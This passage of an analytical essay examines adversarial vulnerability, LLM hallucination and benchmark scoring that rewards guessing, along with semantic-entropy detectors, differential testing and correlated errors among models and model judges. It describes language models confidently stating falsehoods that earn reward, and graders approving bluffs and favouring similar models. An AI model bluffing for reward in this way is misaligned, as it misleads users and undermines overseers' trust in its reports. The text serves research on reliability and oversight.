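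The vulnerability is also hard to treat as damage to an ability the network would otherwise have had in full. The patterns that let an attacker fool a classifier are the same ones that gave 43.7 per cent accuracy in the mislabelling experiment, so they benefit the network in a way that smoke does not benefit lungs. According to Buckner, when Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training data, the networks became less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images.

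A defender of the clause could treat the usual training data as part of the network's nature and count only unusual data as an outside agent. This revision works for tampering. Nakkiran points out that someone who could imperceptibly alter every training picture could make a classifier systematically confuse its classes. That person would be an outside agent as clearly as smoke is. But the invisible patterns are in ordinary photographs, so under the revised clause the vulnerability they cause would belong to the network's nature and count as normal. Moreover, a training set is usual only because most networks learn from it or from something like it, and the clause was supposed to work without that kind of comparison.

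Whether the clause applies also depends on what causes the vulnerability, and researchers disagree about that. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right that the network's design is the cause, then the cause is internal and the clause does not apply. Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the mislabelling experiment, say in their reply that they never meant to blame the data alone, since some designs may be unable to learn the fragile patterns.

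In one of Nakkiran's experiments, the network's vulnerability had both inside and outside causes. He trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The task has a simple solution that resists even large changes to the pictures, and the network was resistant after one pass through the data. After further training, it had fitted the wrong labels and become highly vulnerable. The wrong labels came from outside, but the harm also required long training. Boorse admitted that in diabetes the difference between inside and outside causes is a matter of degree, and it is no clearer here. The longer-window reply does better in this case, because the early checkpoint had the resistance that the later one had lost.

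### Peers, people and specifications

Comparison with peers is the least helpful test. By the statistical criterion, an ordinary classifier that an attacker can fool on almost any picture is normal, because ordinary classifiers typically have this weakness. The criterion may even count against more resistant classifiers. The most resistant CIFAR-10 classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6 per cent, which is 5.3 points below the median of the public leaderboard that Bunzel used. An engineer who compared classifiers on ordinary accuracy alone would be more likely to investigate the resistant one than any of the others. Hausman's readily attainable better state is not available either, because resistance is still incomplete and reduces ordinary accuracy.

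Judging networks by human vision gives the opposite verdict almost by definition, since an image is an adversarial example only if people do not notice the change. But people are not a perfect standard. Buckner cites one study in which altered pictures fooled people who had little time to look, and another in which people shown nonsense images could often guess which label a network would give them. It is also unclear why a network should have to see as people do. Buckner notes that artificial images usually have no true label to settle disagreements between people and networks. That is right for the nonsense images, but the correct label for a slightly altered photograph of a panda is still "panda", because a panda was in front of the camera, however people or other networks classify the picture.

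Under the specification standard, whether a classifier malfunctions depends on what someone asked for. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that standard training "does not specify that the chosen function be resistant to adversarial examples". If the training objective is the whole specification, a vulnerable classifier meets it. A company that sorts holiday photographs may want only high ordinary accuracy, and for that purpose a resistant classifier would be the worse product. Buckner describes a stop sign with stickers on it that a recognition system read as a yield sign. If a carmaker specified that its system must read any sign a driver could read, the misreading is a malfunction, even if every other maker's system would misread the sign too.

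With the benchmarks, a buyer can write such a specification in numbers, giving the largest change an attacker may make and the lowest accuracy the classifier may have with and without that change. If a buyer demanded 90 per cent robust accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 test, all 98 classifiers on the ranking would fail. Schwartz would call a whole line of printers defective if they were slower than the box promised, but the printers' makers knew how to build a faster one, whereas nobody has yet entered a classifier that meets the buyer's demand. People can label the altered pictures correctly, so the demand is possible to meet in principle, but it is closer to a research goal than to a standard for judging today's networks.

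## False answers given with confidence

A language model can answer an ordinary question falsely without anyone altering its input, as someone must to create an adversarial example. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

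### Rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the number of false answers divided by the total number of false answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that declined every question it could not answer correctly would have a rate of zero.

Every model on the ranking had the fault in the October 2026 version. The lowest rates were 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 per cent for Command A+. A model can get a low rate without knowing much, by declining to answer almost every question. In August, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B on an older version of the test.

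The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 68 per cent of the questions right. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, was 46. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model answered about 22 per cent of the questions falsely, or about two-thirds of those it did not get right.

*Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports that on the older version of the test in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a false answer to 86 per cent of the questions it did not get right, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. An engineer comparing the three might judge GPT-5.5 defective and pass Claude Opus 4.7, even though its rate was more than a third. A cut-off two standard deviations from the mean could not flag even GPT-5.5, because by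 Cantelli's inequality no member of a group of three can be that far from the mean.

Developers run their own tests, so their figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model makes slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Mythos Preview, reports that on factual questions in several languages the model was wrong 12.1 per cent of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2 per cent of the time. By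 Artificial Analysis's measure, that would be a rate of about 18 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually hard, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives OpenAI's 2025 figures for ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, where the share of incorrect claims ranged from 4.5 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning to 12.9 per cent for the older GPT-4o.

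### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, attribute confident false answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict a very large body of text and becomes a base model. They prove that a base model will generate errors even if every statement in its training text is true.

The proof relates generating statements to judging them. Sort all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors. Then set a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which are which. Any language model can take the test, because it gives every statement a probability. It passes a statement as valid if the probability is above 1/E. If m is the share of items it gets wrong, the share of errors in the text that it generates is at least

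2m − V/E − δ.

There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so V/E is small. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training text.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. It accepts an error as valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, it must also generate those errors at least a tenth of the time. It rejects a valid statement only if it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/E, so the rejected valid statements have a total probability of at most V/E. Apart from δ, the rest of the probability they should have had goes to errors. The bound contains a factor of 2 because each kind of item makes up half of the test.

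A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has learned the format of dates but nothing about a certain person's birthday, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes m one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

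A base model could escape the bound only if δ were large, and training tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the loss would change if the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold were scaled up or down together. If δ were not close to zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so enough training would already have made that change.

Sometimes the fault is in the model's design. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model has to treat them alike, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If those are the only possible endings, every trigram model is wrong at least half the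 time, and an engineer who compared trigram models only with one another would never find one that did better.

### Facts that appear once

Most birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20 per cent of the birthday examples are for people whose birthday appears only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

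The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once in its training text. They matter because the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear once, there must be many more that the text never mentions, and the model errs on those.

The guaranteed minimum error rate is below the share because the theorem subtracts corrections, one of which shrinks as the number of examples grows. With a share of 20 per cent, the minimum is about 18 per cent for a hundred million examples but only about 8 per cent for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method comes close to this minimum.

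A model does not have to make such errors, however. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers what it can and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is a bad model of ordinary text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Since developers train base models further before release, a better state looks attainable. Hausman requires this before calling a nearly universal condition a disease. It is less clear how much developers would have to sacrifice to reach that state. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work in which, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

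The theory also needs a definition of a false statement. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. This definition resembles the statistical criterion, with documents as the reference class, and has the same weakness. It counts Wikipedia's errors as facts and true statements missing from Wikipedia as hallucinations. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by sorting statements into valid ones and errors at the start and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones.

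### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the base model further, often partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think false answers survive this training because of how the field scores its tests. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined mark each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit for that response, but may still score it below a fair answer that contains false statements.

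Suppose a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if the answer is a birthday picked at random from 365 days.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering earns on average

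p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p greater than t. A test-setter who wants answers only when they are at least 75 per cent likely to be right should therefore take off three points for each wrong one. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of two, but their formula gives three.)

Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions. Both are certain to get 60 right and have a one-in-ten chance of getting each of the other 40 right. One model abstains on those 40, and the other answers them all, getting 4 right and 36 wrong.

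| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −260 |

The October ranking contains a similar real case. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, against 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Carbon got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, while Fable got about 68 per cent right and 22 per cent wrong. If only right answers counted, Fable would be about 9 points ahead.

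Kalai and colleagues propose that the best-known tests state the penalty for a false answer in the question, because new hallucination tests would have little influence while many others reward guessing. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a false answer does, much as Schwartz lets consequences shift the cut-off for dysfunction. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies by use, so they prefer an explicit threshold, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

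They argue from incentives, not from an experiment in which changing the scoring lowered the rate. The figures for Mythos 5.1 fit their argument, since fewer abstentions produced more right answers and more wrong ones. But developers have released models with very different rates while the same tests were in use, so the tests do not lead every developer to the same result.

### What training rewarded

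Under the statistical criterion, a model functions normally if it gives no more false answers than its peers. The selected-effects account may not classify these answers as malfunctions either, because training, if it counts as selection, may have favoured guessing. When training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, a model earns more reward by always answering than by abstaining when unsure. The account would then treat a model that confidently gives a false birthday as functioning properly and one that abstains as malfunctioning.

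A defender of the account can reply that a test of this kind gives points only for true answers. The selected effect is therefore giving true answers, and false answers are a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. On this view, a false answer is a failure to perform the function, however many models fail in the same way. Millikan's example of mating displays is similar, since most of them may fail.

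This reply works well for single answers but less well for the tendency that produces them. Guessing raised the total reward even when only one guess in ten was right. A bird whose display usually attracts no mate is not defective if displaying still brought its ancestors more offspring than staying quiet. Likewise, on this account, a false answer can be a failure even if the part of the network that favors answering over saying "I don't know" has no defect.

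The reply also assumes that graders can tell true answers from false ones. In four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, another language model grades the answers, and they warn that it may sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct. If training uses such graders, some false answers do earn a reward, and training selects partly for producing convincing falsehoods.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. Kalai and colleagues note that language models copy errors from their training data. On the selected-effects account, a component that reproduces a common misconception is no more defective than the one that reproduced common spelling mistakes. Kalai and colleagues say that the second stage of training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can do so because the people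 who run it judge answers by a different standard from the pretraining loss.

A user can set such a standard in a prompt. In the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, the user requested a date only if the model knew it. The three false dates violated that instruction, and they would have violated it even if every other model had also given false dates.

### Ten answers to one question

False answers usually concern different facts in different models, and often different facts within one model's output, so Boorse's location reply may apply to them as it did to tooth decay. Comparing answers across all questions is too coarse, because a model that gives few false answers overall may still get most obscure birthdays wrong, and a false answer about one would then be typical. A finer comparison is between one answer and the other answers that the same model gives to the same question.

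Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector that uses this comparison to catch confabulations. These are false answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as a random seed. The seed here controls the random choice of words when a trained model writes an answer, not the randomness in training. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant of the protein one time and the wrong one the next.

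The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with only the seed changed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer about the capital of France. Another language model judges this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a number that is low when most answers fall in one group and high when they are spread over many.

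If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Ten answers with ten different meanings give −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers. If seven answers share one meaning and the other three share another, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten have the same meaning, it is 0. A more complex version of the method also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and the two versions performed about equally well.

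The detector marks a question as risky but doesn't identify which answers are false. If the model gives ten different answers, one may be right, but it is as unusual as the other nine. In Boorse's terms, the model has no typical answer to that question for the false ones to deviate from. When the detector gives a high value, users should distrust every answer to the question or look the matter up.

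### How well the detector works

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models from three families, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. They withheld the passages that contained some of the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Their main measure was the chance that the detector gives a higher reliability score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

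Semantic entropy scored best of the four methods, averaging 0.790 over the thirty combinations of model and question set. Entropy calculated from the wording of the answers, without grouping them by meaning, averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true, after showing it some solved examples, averaged 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled right and wrong answers averaged 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question absent from its training data. Semantic entropy still misranks about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

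The researchers also tested longer texts by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and they checked 150 of the claims by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions to which the claim would be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again did better overall than asking the model whether the claims were true.

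Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly marked the answer as a likely confabulation.

### The same wrong answer every time

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their method is that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data or because its reasoning fails systematically. If all ten answers are the same falsehood, the entropy is 0, just as it is for ten identical true answers. Boorse made an exception to his location reply for any spot that is typically decayed, and the detector similarly fails on any question that the model typically answers with the same falsehood.

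Kalai and colleagues give an example between the two extremes. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1. All ten answers were wrong, but because they fell into only two groups, their entropy was at most 0.69. Ten different answers would have given 2.30. The error probably came from a limitation of the model rather than a missing fact. Language models read tokens, not letters, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counts reliably.

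How well the method works therefore depends on why an answer is false. It works well when the training text never mentioned the fact, because nothing then steers the model towards one wrong answer more than another. It is much weaker on errors copied from the text or built into the model. Farquhar and colleagues scored it on wrong answers of every kind, so these errors counted against it. They took its success as evidence that confabulations are a principal kind of error.

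Further training could change that balance. A base model's ten answers reflect the probabilities it learned, so ignorance makes them vary. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities match how often it is right before reinforcement learning (training by reward), but not after. If this training taught a model to settle on one guess for each question, its ignorance would stay the same but its answers would stop varying, and the false answer would then be typical of the model. The chat models that Farquhar and colleagues tested had already had further training, and any such effect was too weak to ruin the method, but those models date from 2023.

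Later detectors rely on the same idea. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) assumes that hallucinated content looks unusual beside the model's typical responses to similar questions. It counts how often each word, or a close synonym, appears across several sampled answers, and treats an answer full of rare words as suspect. This is close to a statistical criterion that uses one model's own answers as the reference class. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also addresses uncertainty about meaning. Like Kalai and colleagues, it traces confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over well-judged abstention.

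*An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) criticises the assumption behind these detectors. A model may produce an invalid explanation with low entropy and high statistical confidence, and a detector that looks only for unusual output will pass it. Asking other models the same question helps only if they do not share the error. To identify the consistent errors in their own tests, Farquhar and colleagues would have needed the reference answers that came with the questions, and a user with a new question has none.

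## Checking one model against another

Someone who doesn't know the right answer to a question can still check a language model's answer by asking a second model and treating disagreement as a warning. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs this way, using a method called differential testing. They run several programs on the same input and treat any difference between the outputs as a sign that at least one program has a fault. The method cannot find a mistake that all the programs make.

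### Compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL tested C compilers, which translate C code into instructions a machine can run. A computer can generate millions of test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each should print. The engineers therefore gave every program to several compilers and compared the results. If one result differed, their software cut the program down from hundreds of lines to a few, and a person looked at it.

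A person had to look at the differences because two compilers can differ and both be correct. The C standard, which officially defines the language, leaves some choices to the people who write compilers. Even when a compiler is wrong, the difference alone doesn't show which one. A crash is easier to judge because it is never the right result.

The software discarded any test on which every compiler gave the same result. This makes sense if bugs in different compilers are unrelated, but it also discards every test on which all the compilers make the same mistake.

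McKeeman also proposed using the method to measure quality. Engineers would run a million tests on competing compilers and, "supposing that the majority rules", count each compiler's failures. This is close to the statistical criterion, with the other compilers as the reference class. But McKeeman allows the makers of a low-scoring compiler to prove the majority wrong, which would require something other than a compiler, such as the C standard.

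### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming applies the same idea while a system is in use. Several programmers separately write programs from the same specification, the system runs all the versions at once, and a vote decides which output to use. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention two systems that used pairs of programs. The slat and flap control system of the Airbus A310 disconnected if its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if the two programs controlling them disagreed.

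Advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, both should then fail on only one in a million. Some advocates also applied this assumption to testing, proposing to run two versions on many inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had used this method, so a mistake that both versions made could have passed as correct.

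Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and checked the outputs against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study.

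Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, more than one program failed. If each program had failed at its own observed rate, independently of the others, this would have happened only about 127 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Students from both universities made each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, so shared teaching does not explain them.

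Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson did not record whether the programs' wrong outputs matched. If they always did, a tester who compared only these two programs would never have found a fault in version 8.

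About half of the faults involved two or more programs. If each test input counts as a separate place, two examples show when Boorse's location reply works.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Although all four made the same mistake, it caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times. Comparing their outputs with those of the other programs would therefore have exposed the mistake nearly every time it caused a failure.

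The location reply does not work for another mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. If the two programs gave the same wrong outputs on those 37, comparing them would have exposed the fault in the first program but not in the second.

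Knight and Leveson admit that all 28 programs might share some further fault that their experiment could not detect. They think this very unlikely, and point out that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion.

The experiment covered a single problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly to it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that some of them had made inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli of NASA shared Knight and Leveson's doubts, arguing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*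 that fault correlation was still debated. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many programs written from one specification, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. How much these programs can reveal about one another depends on whether the models that write them make different mistakes.

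### Networks as each other's answer key

In software testing, an oracle is whatever tells the tester the right output. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes differential testing as a "pseudo-oracle" for programs that have no real one, and most neural networks are such programs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied the method to fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. Their method has four steps:

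1. Take an input that all three networks classify in the same way. Nobody needs to label it.
2. Pick one network at random and change the input a little at a time, so that this network becomes less confident in its answer while the others stay confident. Each change also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, so that the tests exercise more of the network.
3. Allow only realistic changes. An image may get lighter or darker, for example, or lose a small rectangle as if something were blocking the camera.
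4. Stop when the networks disagree, and save the input.

Starting from 2,000 inputs for each network, the researchers found between 789 and 2,000 that made the networks disagree. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right and crashed into the guard rail when given a slightly darker version of the picture.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a mistake that all the tested networks make. They did not consider this a significant problem, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, which they thought made shared mistakes unlikely. But they did not measure how likely such mistakes are, and there are reasons to doubt that they are rare. The three driving networks they tested were variants of one Nvidia design, trained on the same recordings. Liu and colleagues had already found that an image altered to fool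 one large network often fooled others. The method's first step also accepts whatever answer the networks agree on, so if all the networks misread a 1 as a 7, the test counts 7 as correct.

Pei and colleagues also trained two copies of a digit classifier, one on clean data and one on data in which 30 per cent of the nines were labelled 1. By comparing them, they traced 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. The comparison worked because one copy had learned from clean data. Two copies trained on the tampered data would probably have made the same mistake, so comparing them would have found few of the mislabelled images.

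### When language models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models share mistakes. They used public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

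| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Rate if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. In the most striking case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

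Models from the same developer agreed more often on their mistakes, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Models built on the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often on Hugging Face. HELM has no comparable figure because the architectures of its many proprietary models are not public.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. When two models of average accuracy from different developers were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74 per cent. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raised the rate of agreement by about 5 percentage points. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces the problem only a little, and choosing more accurate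 ones makes it worse.

Some of this agreement may not reflect a common fault. Kim and colleagues note that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are close to the right one. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, as it arguably was for a few of the 526 sentence pairs on which all hundred BERT copies were marked wrong. Two models that both gave the true answer to such a question would seem to share a mistake, and accurate models would do so more often. But when both models give an answer that really is wrong, comparing them will not reveal the error, whatever the reason they agree.

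### What a comparison misses

The share of a model's errors that a comparison misses depends on how often the second model is wrong on the same questions, and on how often the two then give the same wrong answer. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 200 wrong. The table compares two cases. In the first, B is wrong on half of the questions that A gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, as on HELM. In the second, the models' errors are independent and the three wrong options are equally likely.

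| | Errors that tend to coincide | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| A is wrong | 200 | 200 |
| A is wrong and B gives the same answer | 60 | 13 |
| A is wrong and B gives a different answer | 140 | 187 |
| A is right and B is wrong | 100 | 160 |
| A and B agree | 760 | 653 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The comparison misses 60 of A's 200 errors (30 per cent) when the models' errors tend to coincide, but only about 7 per cent when they are independent. The models whose errors coincide also agree on more questions, so someone without the correct answers might think them more reliable, although every model in the table is right 80 per cent of the time.

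If an engineer treats each question as a separate place, Boorse's location reply can cover the 140 errors on which B gives a different answer. It does not cover the other 60, because A and B give the same wrong answer on those questions. Semantic entropy likewise misses an error when a model repeats the same falsehood.

A third model would help only where it doesn't make the same mistake as A and B. Even then, if A and B shared a wrong answer, they would outvote it. By McKeeman's measure of quality, the failure would count against the third model, although it was the only one that got the answer right.

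### Similarity and capability

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because they are usually right, so the rate of agreement is a poor measure of how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

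The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has four options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3.

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. Their sum for models A and B is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. κ is zero when the models' errors are independent and 0.31 when their errors tend to coincide and they agree on 0.76 of the questions. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two options count as similar even if they choose differently.

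Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes. This was true for two sets of difficult questions and for the separate subjects within them. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Their analysis of the causes was only preliminary.

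Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, so the trend does not seem to depend on how researchers define similarity. But the two studies share some data, since both used answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and neither covers the models of 2026.

### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to approve mistakes it would make itself. If B graded A in the example where errors coincide, and accepted only answers that matched its own, it would mark 60 wrong answers right and 100 right answers wrong. B would score A at 76 per cent, close to the true 80, although 160 of its 1,000 marks would be wrong.

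Kim and colleagues tested this by using some models' answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it often especially overrated models from its own developer. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers.

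Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Better models tend both to resemble the judges and to deserve higher scores, so the researchers then controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

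Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking is not enough to make the ranking fair. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B approved 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right and the Llama model 51 per cent.

### Three forecasters

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure for shared errors. The study used 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give a probability of "yes" for each question. A model's error was this probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three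 models work almost like a single forecaster.

The questions were already settled, so the models could have learned some of the outcomes in training. When Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models had got right with extreme confidence, the mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78.

The figure is harder to interpret than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose that half of all questions end in yes, and that two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcome. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the forecasts is 0.04 and the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. The correlation between their errors is then

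0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

These forecasters have nothing in common, but both are too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not by itself show that the models share a bias.

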